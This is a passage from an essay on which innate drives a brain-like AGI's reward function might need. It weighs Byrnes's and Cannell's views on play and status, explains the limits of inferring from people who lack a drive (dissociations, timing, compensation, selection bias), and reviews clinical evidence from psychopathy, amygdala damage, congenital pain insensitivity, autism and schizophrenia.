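Cannell believes that fun emerges from curiosity and empowerment, and he gives the example of a chasing game his dog and cat invented. At first the cat was about as likely to attack as the dog, but it kept losing the wrestling matches and came to prefer running and jumping to safety. According to Cannell, the cat learned that being pinned under a dog leaves it few options. He argues that a general drive to keep options open explains this better than a separate innate aversion to every kind of bad situation. He concedes that his account doesn't explain why the cat holds back with its claws and the dog with its teeth.

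Byrnes replies that this explains the cat's tactics once a game has started, but not why the animals start one when they could lie on the couch. Play-fighting presumably makes them better at real fighting, but that benefit may be years away, so trial and error can't teach it. Cannell answers that distant benefits are exactly what a drive for empowerment is for. Byrnes thinks this confuses whether play-fighting really gives an animal more options later with whether the animal expects it to. The drive can act only on what the animal has come to expect, and a kitten that has never seen a real fight has no grounds for expecting one. Cannell replies that the kitten needn't know the future, because its brain estimates its options from whatever it knows at the time. That's a fair description of his theory, but it doesn't explain what a kitten knows that would make it start wrestling.

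Rats without a cortex still play with each other, so their play can hardly depend on sophisticated learning there. Cannell says such experiments are misleading about people, because animals with larger brains rely on the cortex much more. But human laughter is involuntary and seems to be a counterpart of other animals' play signals. Byrnes has the stronger argument if "fun" means the play of young mammals. But as Cannell says, people use the word for almost anything they enjoy, including activities such as chess that can be explained without an innate drive.

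The dispute about status is the hardest to settle. Cannell argues that infants have to learn to control even their own limbs, and that a general drive for control would extend to a parent's opinion as well as the position of an arm, since both are hidden facts that strongly affect what happens next. On this view, a child who wants control will try to influence what other people think, and so will come to seek status without an innate drive for it. Byrnes thought Cannell had mostly accepted that something in the genome makes people want status, but Cannell writes in his inserted reply that the status drive is "not truly innate at all".

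The argument from infancy shows that a general drive could produce status-seeking, but not that it does so in people. Heritability doesn't decide the matter either, since it can be explained whether the motive is innate or learned. A better test is to look for cases in which people want approval that can't give them any control. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes observes, for a different purpose, that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, even though the character can't do anything for them. This favours a dedicated social reward, although someone on Cannell's side could call it a learned habit that has spread to situations where it brings no benefit.

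Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than these arguments suggest. When Byrnes proposed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell said that sounded reasonable. Byrnes expects about thirty separate innate social reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about five. Cannell's strongest general point is that the brainstem has no room for a special reward for each of the countless things people can learn to do. Byrnes agrees, and doesn't think there is one for ballet or touch-typing. But he compares two learners with identical bodies, one with only a general drive for empowerment and the other with a few extra rewards for useful skills such as standing up. The second should learn faster, so we should expect evolution to have added some rewards of this kind. This is a good reason to expect more innate rewards than Cannell does, but it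 doesn't show which ones we have.

### What the genome can point to

Byrnes denies that status as such can be an innate goal, though he thinks something innate lies behind status-seeking. The genome would have to connect a reward to the thought of having status, but a child's brain contains no such thought until the child has learned about popularity, promotions or whatever else counts in that society. Byrnes calls this the symbol-grounding problem, and it is also why the genome could not attach the mouse's escape reflex to the visual cortex.

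The genome can build only crude detectors in the brainstem. The mouse's bird detector responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the mouse's view, and the evidence for an innate face detector in people suggests something similarly simple. Byrnes applies the same limit to the theory that humans innately like savannas with trees and water. He doubts that evolution could fit in a proper tree detector when it has only about 25,000 genes to build an entire animal. He thinks people may instead enjoy some simple visual pattern that such landscapes happen to contain, in which case certain abstract paintings would contain it too.

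A commenter who disagreed with Byrnes about status argued that people seek prestige in very different forms, so their planning seems to aim at a single concept. Byrnes answers with the example of Bob, who wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch and dreams of being a movie star at dinner. A system in Bob's brainstem could mark each of these imagined futures as desirable without any concept in Bob's mind connecting them, and Bob may not even know the word "status".

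Byrnes thinks the innate part is, very roughly, a reward for believing that other people like you. But being liked also sounds like a learned concept, so he has to explain how the brainstem could recognise it. He proposes, in outline, that the brainstem has direct access to a person's own feelings. The brain can use these feelings to label the concepts of feelings it learns, and the same labels then apply when the person thinks about how somebody else feels.

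Cannell has a more general solution, which he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An innate circuit crudely detects something important, and the cortex later learns a much better concept of the same thing. Because the two tend to be active at the same time, the innate circuit can locate the learned concept and connect to it. His example is sexual attraction, where simple detectors for symmetry and human shapes could lead the brain to its learned concept of an attractive person. Byrnes thinks this is very much on the right track. The genome can therefore reach a learned concept if that concept reliably occurs alongside something simple enough for an innate circuit to detect.

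*The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024) offers a proof of concept in an artificial network. Nothing in the network specifies in advance which sense its input will come from, but after training, an outside system can find certain concepts in it that were chosen beforehand. The paper applies this to the human desire for social acceptance. Children might derive that desire from hunger, by noticing that social cues predict food, or it might be innate, like imprinting in birds. The result makes the innate explanation more credible in principle, but it isn't evidence that brains work this way.

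In Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes says he has no good answer to what kind of reward leads to revenge or a sense of fairness, and that the true answers must be far more convoluted than anything he has seen in the literature. His later sketch of an answer, published in 2024, now centres on four innate rewards: for a friend's pleasure, a friend's approval, an enemy's suffering and provoking an enemy. He derives pride and status-seeking from the reward for approval. He is still revising parts of this inventory, and in June 2026 he added a note to an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying readers probably shouldn't bother with it.

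### Panksepp's seven systems as a first list

A designer could start from Panksepp's seven mammalian systems (seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic or grief, and play) instead of everyday words for motives. Some of the sorting would already be done, because the list includes rage and play but not revenge or chess, and it also leaves out money and self-preservation.

Panksepp's list is of emotions, so it leaves out hunger, thirst and pain, all of which a reward function might contain. Carruthers gives a similar list that includes food, drink and warmth. Panksepp's list also has no obvious place for a reward for approval, because care and grief concern attachment to others rather than wanting them to think well of you.

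Each item also has several parts. Carruthers describes an emotional system as having its own triggers, typical behaviours and ways of learning, as well as some innate settings for what is good or bad. One night of vomiting can put a person off chicken for a long time, while learning to like a new taste may take many attempts. A designer who includes disgust has to decide whether she wants only the bad feeling or the one-shot learning as well.

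The main criticism of such lists is that the separate emotions on them aren't innate. James Russell, Lisa Feldman Barrett and others hold that people start out with only two dimensions of feeling, pleasant versus unpleasant and calm versus aroused, and learn the rest from their culture. On this view, rage and grief would come off the list along with status. Carruthers thinks several critics have refuted this view, though one he cites is Panksepp himself. He adds that it can't explain hunger and thirst, which are plainly distinct from the beginning.

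Even if Russell and Barrett are right, a scale from pleasant to unpleasant only records rewards, and something has to determine what counts as pleasant before any learning has happened. Responses to sugar and pain, and probably some response to other people, would still be innate, and the designer would still have to find out which of them a learner can do without.

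## What can be inferred from a person who lacks a drive

Byrnes's argument about sociopaths has a general form that works for any drive:

1. This person is generally intelligent.
2. This person lacks drive X.
3. So general intelligence does not require X.

If one person lacks drive X and still has general intelligence, then general intelligence does not require X, just as one ostrich disproves the claim that all birds fly. But a designer needs to consider three other possibilities before leaving X out of a machine. X may still be a great help. A learner may manage without X, but not if drive Y is missing too. And if the person had X as a child and lost it later, X may have been necessary at the time.

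### Dissociations in neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists learn about the mind partly from people whose brain damage has destroyed one ability and spared another, a pattern called a dissociation. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), explains why a single case is often not enough to show that two abilities depend on separate systems. His example, from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Rare words are harder, so mild damage to a single reading system could affect them first.

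The usual remedy is to look for a double dissociation, in which one patient can do task I but not task II and another shows the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both patients. For example, after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, a man known as HM could repeat six digits he had just heard but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. After a head injury, another man, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, but his long-term learning was normal. Together, these cases made it more likely that short-term and long-term memory depend on partly separate systems.

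Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate systems. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced one in a single artificial neural network trained to get from written words to their meanings. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's feedback connections and depended less on its forward connections. Damage to the forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the feedback connections mainly impaired concrete words, although the network had no separate module for either. *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (Dunn and Kirsner, 2003) discusses the general question. Kadlec and van Rooij recommend an earlier framework by the same pair, in which a stronger pattern, the reversed association, is enough to infer at least two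 processes. A reversed association occurs when scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, is not a reliable way to uncover how the mind is organised.

Most of this dispute is about how to divide the mind into parts, and the inference about drives doesn't depend on that. If Plaut's damaged network can read concrete words but not abstract ones, then reading abstract words isn't necessary for reading concrete ones, whatever the network looks like inside. The same reasoning applies to KF. The leading theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, and when Shallice first heard about KF, he said such a patient was theoretically impossible. KF was evidence against that theory even without HM.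 Likewise, we can show that intelligence doesn't require curiosity without finding a curious creature that isn't intelligent. Such a creature would show only that curiosity isn't sufficient for intelligence, which everyone already accepts.

Shallice's point about difficulty also applies to drives. Someone without a drive might do well on an intelligence test and still be unable to found a company, just as his patient could read only the common words. Davies also stresses that neuropsychologists reason to the best explanation of their evidence, without any special rule of logic. The argument about drives is deductive, but its premises need this ordinary kind of evidence. Researchers can't directly observe that a person lacks a drive, so they have to infer it from behaviour, questionnaires or the location of an injury, and they can get it wrong.

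### Weak or absent?

A low score on a test of sympathy shows that a person has unusually little sympathy, not that they have none. A common cutoff for "impaired" is two standard deviations below average, and if scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of healthy people fall below it.

Byrnes suspects that many of his own examples are like this. He thinks it implausible that evolution gave sociopaths or autistic people fundamentally different social circuitry. He expects instead that everyone's circuitry has many adjustable settings for the strength of each drive, and that some people have a setting so low that the drive is effectively absent. Even a drive that weak may matter to a designer. If, to use invented numbers, a learner needed 1% of the usual strength of some drive to get started, a person with 2% would become intelligent and seem to prove the drive inessential, but a machine with none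 would fail.

Chance can also make a drive look weaker than it is. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route, and argued that they were the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who screens thousands of people for high intelligence and low sympathy will find some whose sympathy scores are low by chance, so it makes sense to retest them with a different measure. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, also warn against treating the average and spread of a small comparison group of healthy people as exact. They use t-distributions, which allow for the uncertainty in a small sample.

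The best evidence that a person completely lacks a drive is a physical reason why it can't operate, such as a gene defect that blocks pain signals. Without such evidence, researchers can check whether people do worse as the drive gets weaker. If they don't, it is less likely that people with none of the drive would do far worse, though it is still possible. A designer who is still worried could include a weak version of the drive, if there is a known way to build it.

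### A drive that has already done its work

If Byrnes is right that a learner needs curiosity only early on, a scientist who loses hers at fifty can't show that an infant could learn without it.

In *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) compared the effects of applying the same kinds of damage to an artificial neural network before and after training. The network learned the past tenses of 500 artificial verbs modelled on English. Most were regular, like "tame" and "tamed", and the rest were exceptions, like "hide" and "hid". Without damage, the network got them all right.

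| Damage | From the start of training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing connections | Losing 80% of them leaves about 90% of regular verbs correct | Losing 2.5% has about the same effect |
| Random noise inside the network | A noise level of 0.2 prevents all learning | The network still gets some verbs right at 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply to small changes in input | Little effect | Vowel-change exceptions such as "hid" fall from 100% correct to 30% |

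The trained network stores what it has learned in its connections, so losing even a few does harm. If it loses connections before training, it can learn with the ones that remain. Noise does more harm before training, because a trained network can tolerate it but an untrained one never gets a clear version of what it has to learn. A drive that directs early learning could follow the same pattern as noise, so that losing it late would do little harm but losing it early would be fatal. The network can't show that curiosity works this way, because it had no drives and learned from correct answers, but it does show that the same damage can have very different effects at different times.

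The reverse mistake is to conclude that every learner needs a drive because someone stopped functioning well after losing it in adulthood (bottom row of the table). A learner that never had the drive might have developed in a way that didn't rely on it.

In people, the effect of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, depends on the age at injury. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found that injuries there during childhood lead to more self-interested moral judgements. They presented 50 imaginary situations, including some where the person could gain by breaking a moral rule, for instance by harming an annoying boss. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) reports that patients injured before the age of five accepted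 such actions most often, followed by those injured between 8 and 17. Patients injured between 30 and 60 rarely accepted them, much like healthy people.

The patients injured as children suggest that people need the region to acquire this kind of judgement. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* proposes that people injured later may be able to compensate with experience they gained while the region was intact. A researcher who had seen only the patients injured as adults would have concluded that this kind of judgement doesn't depend on the region.

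According to the review *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, early brain damage tends to cause milder cognitive problems than later damage but more severe social and moral ones. The review describes two patients whom Anderson and colleagues studied. One had been hit by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had a frontal lobe tumour removed at three months. As young adults, both scored normally on tests of general knowledge, memory and verbal reasoning, but they lied, stole and showed no remorse, although they came from stable homes and had well-adjusted siblings.

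These two people are good evidence that the timing of damage matters, but they don't establish whether someone can be generally intelligent without the drives behind sympathy and guilt. Neither could keep a job or make realistic plans, so they fall well short of doing the work of a capable adult. They also may not lack those drives. Their injuries were in the cortex, which in Byrnes's theory contains no innate drives. Both had a normal sweat response to a sudden loud noise, so at least some of their innate reactions were intact. In a gambling game, though, they did not develop the sweat response that healthy players learn to have before a risky choice, so they had trouble learning to anticipate punishment.

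People who never had the drive are the most useful cases for a designer, because a machine built without it will never have had it either. A person who lost the drive later shows only that a mature mind can manage without it.

### Two drives that can replace each other

Suppose a learner becomes intelligent if it has drive A, drive B or both, because each makes it explore enough to learn about the world.

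| Drive A | Drive B | Does it become intelligent? | Who would show this? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | Present | Yes | Most people |
| Absent | Present | Yes | Someone born without A |
| Present | Absent | Yes | Someone born without B |
| Absent | Absent | No | Someone born without both |

A learner may need at least one of two drives, A and B, without needing either one in particular. A person born without A who still learns proves that A is not necessary, and a person born without B can prove the same of B. But a designer who therefore leaves out both will build a machine that learns nothing. Curiosity and a drive to keep one's options open might be such a pair, since either could make an infant explore.

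Studying people who lack both A and B could correct the mistake, but they would be very hard to find. If one person in 10,000 lacked A and, independently, one in 10,000 lacked B, only one in 100 million would lack both, or about 80 of the world's eight billion people. Doctors would probably diagnose each of them with a severe intellectual disability and have no reason to suspect two missing drives.

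No dedicated study of people who lack two drives is available to show how common such pairs are. The nearest evidence comes from Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, who built a second network with two routes from input to output. They damaged one or both routes before training, trained the network, and then damaged it again. The second round of damage impaired these networks more than it impaired networks that had started out intact. Even networks that had coped reasonably well with the early damage had less spare capacity.

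Testing every combination of drives isn't practical. Byrnes expects people to have roughly thirty innate social reactions, and thirty drives make 435 pairs and more than a billion possible sets. Looking for people who lack many drives at once is more efficient, because one such person rules out more combinations than many people who each lack one. If someone without A, B, C and D is generally intelligent, a learner can do without all four at once, as long as it has everything else that person has.

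That last condition applies to every human case. A designer wants to know whether the drives she plans to keep are enough, and no person has only those drives. Even if each drive on the inessential list were missing in some intelligent person, the machine would still be the first learner to lack all of them at once.

### Something else doing the job

Something other than a drive, such as a learned habit, can substitute for a missing drive. Someone who can't feel pain might avoid serious injury by checking for cuts and burns every evening, as her parents taught her. Her case disproves the claim that pain is necessary, but it shows only that a person can manage without pain if she has careful parents and can follow their advice. A machine at the start of training may have no such teachers and no ability to follow advice.

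The two-route network shows how compensation can work. One route ran directly from input to output, and the other passed through an extra layer. In an undamaged network, the direct route became more important for regular verbs and the indirect route for exceptions. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith damaged one route before training, the other took over part of its job, but overall performance was worse. They concluded that researchers can't simply assume Residual Normality, their term for the idea that the rest of a system develops normally when one part is missing.

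*How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2002), a reply, disputes this conclusion. It argues that there is no evidence for such reorganisation in any developmental disorder, and that the evidence supports Residual Normality. That would make a person born without a drive easier to interpret, because the rest of her mind would be much like anyone else's. But if Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith are right, the rest of her mind may have developed differently to make up for the loss, and a machine would need the same flexibility.

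Compensation also requires something that can take over the missing drive's job. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith discuss a model of infant vision in which one channel identifies objects and another tracks where they are. Neither could replace the other, because an object's shape contains no information about its location. So before a designer relies on a human case, she should work out what the missing drive normally does, find what did that job in this person, and check that her machine will have it. The substitute is often what other people have taught the person.

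### The people who succeeded

In another invented example, two groups of people differ only in whether they have a certain drive. Of those with the drive, 10% become capable scientists, compared with 5% of those without it. Among 1,000 people who lack the drive, 50 become capable scientists, instead of the 100 we would expect if they had it.

The 50 scientists who lack the drive prove that science doesn't require it. They also make its absence look harmless, because anyone who interviews them will meet 50 good scientists and find nothing wrong. But lacking the drive harmed 50 other people, who would have become scientists if they'd had it. No one can identify them, because most people with the drive don't become scientists either.

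If lacking a drive makes people less likely to become scientists, they will be underrepresented among scientists. Suppose that 1% of a population of 100,000 lacks the drive, and that 50 of those 1,000 people become scientists, compared with 9,900 of the other 99,000. People without the drive then make up 1% of the population but only about 0.5% of the scientists. To notice this, a researcher has to know how common the missing drive is in the general population. Knowing many successful people without it isn't enough. Byrnes's guess that people with typical social drives are slightly underrepresented among brilliant scientists also depends on such a comparison. It would be good evidence if someone measured how common those drives are among brilliant scientists and in the general population.

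Byrnes's sociopaths are a selected sample in this sense, since he describes them as high-functioning. That doesn't weaken his argument that some social drives are unnecessary, but his examples can't show whether lacking those drives makes success less likely. Selection can also bias results the other way. Researchers who recruit from clinics and prisons, where they mostly find people whose lives have gone badly, may overestimate the harm of lacking a drive. They can avoid both problems by starting with everyone who lacks the drive, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and counting the failures as well as the successes.

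A developer may be able to tolerate a halved success rate. If the human figures carried over to machines, which they may not, she would need about 20 training runs per success instead of 10. If the rate fell to one in a million, a single successful person without the drive would still show that it isn't necessary, but it would be essential in practice because no developer could rely on such odds.

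### A checklist for judging a case

The answers to questions 1 to 3 determine whether the case shows that a learner can do without the drive from the start. Questions 4 and 5 concern whether the result applies to a particular machine, and question 6 concerns the disadvantages of leaving the drive out.

1. What has the person actually done? Look for work as hard as the work the machine is supposed to do, since a normal IQ score may not be enough.
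2. Is the drive absent or only weak? Look for a physical cause, or for the same result on several different measures.
3. When did the person lose it? Give the most weight to people who never had it.
4. Which of the other drives on the inessential list does the person still have? Any of them might be making up for the missing one.
5. What else might be doing the drive's job, and will the machine have it?
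6. How did researchers find the person, and how many people without the drive failed?

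## What the clinical cases show

Byrnes supports his view of the social drives with examples of sociopaths, autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and SM, a woman who has lost her amygdala, a part of the brain that helps it respond to threats. He spends only a few sentences on these examples, and what he says about sociopaths comes from knowing a couple. Researchers have tested SM and people from the other three groups. They have also studied people who can't feel pain and people who have lost so much motivation that they hardly act. The people who can't feel pain provide some of the clearest evidence about any single drive.

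### Psychopathy

Researchers usually speak of psychopathy rather than sociopathy, and the standard test for it is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and gives a score out of 40. Researchers often count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy. The checklist covers four groups of traits: interpersonal (such as manipulation), affective (such as a lack of empathy or remorse), lifestyle (such as impulsiveness) and antisocial (such as crime). Only the affective group comes close to describing a weak drive, and someone can get a high total partly by being reckless and having a long criminal record.

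Psychopathic traits are almost unrelated to intelligence. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis that pooled 152 results from 34,253 people, found a correlation of −0.075. An earlier meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), found −0.07. If psychopathy and IQ both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.075 means people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy have an average IQ of about 98. About 12% of them would score above 115, compared with 16% of the whole population.

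The affective traits matter most for sorting drives, and the evidence on them is slightly less favorable to Byrnes. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* found that people with stronger interpersonal traits were a little more intelligent than average (a correlation of about 0.14), while people with stronger affective traits were a little less so (about −0.16). At that second correlation, someone two standard deviations above average on affective traits would be expected to score roughly five IQ points below average. The estimate comes from a dozen samples at most, and even if it is right, plenty of callous people still have high IQs.

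*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reports a result that is harder to dismiss, a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence in the pooled scores of 966 people from seven studies. Most of the studies gave about −0.1 on their own. The pooled figure could be closer to the truth, because studies that recruit only one kind of person tend to underestimate correlations. It could also come from differences between the samples, for example if the most psychopathic group had the least schooling. At −0.32, only about 4% of people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have IQs above 115. That would be a real disadvantage, but it wouldn't mean that intelligence requires the traits psychopathic people lack.

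If a little sympathy were enough to get a learner started, IQ should fall steeply at the highest psychopathy scores. The same data show no sign of such a fall, since a straight line accounted for 10.4% of the variation in IQ and the best curve for 11.3%. But the data can't rule out a steep fall beyond the range of scores found in people, and they are based on the total psychopathy score rather than the affective traits alone.

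IQ tests don't measure whether someone can carry out the elaborate plans that impressed Byrnes. Burghart, Schmidt and Mier (2024), in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, combined 50 studies of 5,694 adults who took tests of self-control, planning, working memory and switching between tasks. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Overall, people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (d = −0.23). The largest deficit was in planning (d = −0.50), which would put the average psychopathic person below about 69% of the comparison group. But the planning results were skewed in the way expected when small studies with unremarkable results go unpublished, so the true deficit is probably smaller.

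Most of the planning problem seems to come from impulsiveness. On questionnaires that separate the traits, planning was clearly worse in people with high disinhibition (−0.46). The result for meanness, the trait nearest to a lack of sympathy, was −0.11 and could easily be zero. Burghart and colleagues conclude that poor executive function goes with antisocial behaviour rather than with psychopathy itself. That is probably right, but in the three planning studies that used the PCL-R or similar tests, people with strong interpersonal and affective traits also did worse (−0.39).

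These planning tests are mazes and puzzles that involve moving balls or discs between pegs. They take minutes, so they measure little of what founding a company requires. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* finds no convincing evidence that manipulative people get ahead in life, which suggests that Byrnes's acquaintances were unusual. These studies don't show how often people with minds like theirs succeed.

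Psychopathy may affect how people learn as well as what they care about. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* reviews evidence that people with strong affective traits of psychopathy have trouble learning from punishments and losses but much less trouble learning from rewards. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* reports that, in a study by Atanassova and her colleagues, people who lacked empathy reacted less to punishments, especially painful ones. According to PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes*, people with more psychopathic traits also tended to go back to their original expectations after a painful result.

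The effect can be too small to change how well people do. In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) had 43 students, and then another 55, learn when to press a button and when to hold back. Students with strong psychopathic traits performed as well as the others. A difference appeared only when the researchers fitted a learning model to the students' choices. In the model, when students expected a loss and did better than expected, those with strong psychopathic traits raised their estimate of that choice by less. The study measured these traits in students by questionnaire, so the result may not hold for prisoners with severe psychopathy.

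*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* argues that psychopathy weakens both sympathy and the response to punishment. If so, an intelligent psychopath is evidence about whether general intelligence needs either. People with psychopathy, like people with amygdala damage, startle less at frightening pictures, sweat less before an expected shock and have trouble recognising fear in others. It is less certain that psychopaths feel less fear. Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil reviewed the evidence in *Parsing fear* (2016) and found deficits in detecting and responding to threats, but little sign that the conscious experience of fear was weaker.

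*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), a meta-analysis, found only small negative correlations between psychopathic traits and empathy. Every modern scale also measures psychopathy as a matter of degree. The clinical cases therefore show that someone with much less sympathy and guilt than usual can be highly intelligent. The traits often appear in childhood, so it is unlikely that sympathy played an essential role early in life and then faded. But nobody has shown that any of these people lack sympathy completely, and they grew up among people who had it.

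### SM and other people without a working amygdala

SM has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that can fill the amygdala with calcium deposits while leaving the surrounding brain largely intact. Byrnes says SM more or less lacks negative social emotions. *The Amygdala and Politics* describes a more specific deficit, a profound absence of fear, with other emotions, including happiness and anger, largely intact.

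Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tried to frighten her by taking her to an exotic pet shop, walking her through a haunted house and showing her scary films. She had told them that she hated snakes and spiders, but in the shop she held a snake for several minutes and kept asking to touch the more dangerous ones. When they asked why, she said she was curious. In the haunted house she led the way and startled one of the actors. She reported little or no fear throughout, and she had felt little in real life either, although people had threatened her with a knife and a gun.

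Two years later, Feinstein and other colleagues found something that did frighten her. In *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage*, they had SM and two other women with the same disease take a single breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with three of the 12 healthy volunteers. SM gasped and tore at the mask. Afterwards she described a fear she hadn't known before. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* adds that people with this kind of damage can also have panic attacks without inhaling carbon dioxide, and that a healthy amygdala may help control panic.

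So SM can still feel fear, but she can't become afraid of things she sees and hears, such as snakes and men with knives. Byrnes's model of the brain predicts something like this, because it puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem rather than with the innate drives. If he is right, SM is missing part of the machinery that learns to predict danger, while at least one innate alarm still works. Her case therefore shows how much a person can do when an innate drive has lost most of its influence, rather than what a person can do without one.

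Her published IQ scores are in the low-average range, roughly 80 to 89. She finished high school and raised children, but she hasn't done the kind of scientific or commercial work that an AGI would have to do. BG, one of the two women who also panicked, is better evidence. Her damage covers nearly the whole amygdala, yet *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets in an individual* describes her as having average intelligence, with normal memory, attention, learning efficiency and mental flexibility. Her identical twin has similar damage. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports that neither twin had a psychiatric disorder at age 40, and both showed less anxiety than healthy women in a game that set possible gains against possible losses.

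It isn't certain when SM's damage began. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* says it arose very early in life, and contrasts her with people whose amygdala was damaged later and who can still recognise a frightened face. This suggests that the amygdala is necessary for learning what fear looks like but not for remembering it. But SM remembers being frightened by a dog as a child, and *Memory and Self* says that the disease usually calcifies the amygdala in adulthood. She may therefore have had ordinary fear while she was learning to walk, talk and stay away from traffic. *Memory and Self* also stresses how much people with the disease differ, which is a reason not to generalise from SM, the most famous of them.

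### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. In some of them, the cause is a fault in SCN9A, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerves need in order to fire. The fault is physical evidence that the drive is absent and not just weak, because the signal can't leave the nerve. There is no comparable evidence for psychopathy.

Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006) identified the gene responsible in *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain*. They had heard of a boy in northern Pakistan who earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on hot coals, but he died before they could examine him, after jumping off a roof around his fourteenth birthday. They then studied six children from three related families. None had ever felt pain, though they could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure. All had bitten and injured their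 lips or tongue in early childhood, and most had had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child began to limp. Their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal. The older ones had learned when other people expect pain, and would pretend to be hurt after a football tackle.

The only evidence of these children's intelligence is the opinion of adults who knew them, because nobody reported IQ scores. A better example of adult ability is Miss C., whom Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall describe in *The Challenge of Pain*. She was a highly intelligent student at McGill University who had never felt pain. As a child she bit off the tip of her tongue while eating, and burned herself badly by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of the window. In the laboratory, electric shocks and very hot water caused her no pain, and her heart rate and blood pressure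 didn't change as they normally would. She died at 29 from infections. Her joints had worn out because she never shifted her weight to relieve them, as other people do without thinking.

People with another form of the disorder, caused by faults in the gene NTRK1, can't feel pain or sweat, and many have an intellectual disability. Their inability to feel pain may not be the cause. The gene also affects how nerve cells in the brain grow and survive, and some children with the disorder have dangerously high fevers, either of which could explain the disability. The SCN9A families are better evidence about whether intelligence needs pain, because they can't feel pain but don't have these other problems.

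Pain isn't necessary for learning to think, but it is very useful for keeping a human body alive. A computer in a data centre has no joints to wear out, and a robot's designer could treat the signal from a damage sensor as information rather than as punishment. These cases don't show that a learner could manage without any punishment, because the people in them still found other things unpleasant, including hunger and disapproval, and could learn from those.

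One woman comes close to lacking both fear and pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH Pseudogene Identified in a Patient with High Anandamide Concentrations and Pain Insensitivity* (Habib et al., 2019) describes a retired Scottish teacher who had felt very little pain all her life and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Her case makes it less likely that every learner needs at least one of the two drives, though her sensitivity to both may be very low rather than absent.

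### Autism and schizophrenia

Clinicians diagnose autism and schizophrenia from patterns of behaviour, and people with the same diagnosis can differ enormously. In a 2025 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, nearly 40% of the autistic eight-year-olds with test results had an intellectual disability. Other autistic people are professors of physics. A designer can't learn much about drives from either fact without also knowing which drives each person has.

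Researchers disagree about whether autistic people lack a social drive. One theory holds that they find faces, voices and company less rewarding from early in life. Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar reject this theory in *Being Versus Appearing Socially Uninterested* (2019), arguing that people misread behaviour such as avoiding eye contact as a lack of social interest. Many autistic people say that they avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable, and that they very much want friends. If Jaswal and Akhtar are right, an autistic physicist is social in an unusual way and may have most of the usual drives. She is still good evidence that someone can do science without a typical social life.

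Schizophrenia is even less useful for this purpose. It usually begins in the late teens or twenties, after a person has learned to talk, read and reason, and many patients take drugs that act on the brain's reward system. On average, people with schizophrenia also do considerably worse than others on tests of memory, attention and reasoning.

It is also unclear which part of motivation schizophrenia affects. In *Reduction of Pavlovian Bias in Schizophrenia*, patients did worse than healthy volunteers when they had to act to win something, but just as well when they had to act to avoid a loss. This suggests a specific problem with reward, but the patients were also less sensitive to punishment, which the same laboratory hadn't found before, and their difficulty in learning from rewards was only weakly related to symptoms such as loss of motivation. A person with schizophrenia can be brilliant,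 but such a case doesn't show that any particular drive is unnecessary for intelligence.

### People who start almost nothing

In every case so far, a person has lost one source of motivation, or has less of it than usual, but still has others. But a few people with damage deep in the brain seem to lose the motivation to do almost anything.

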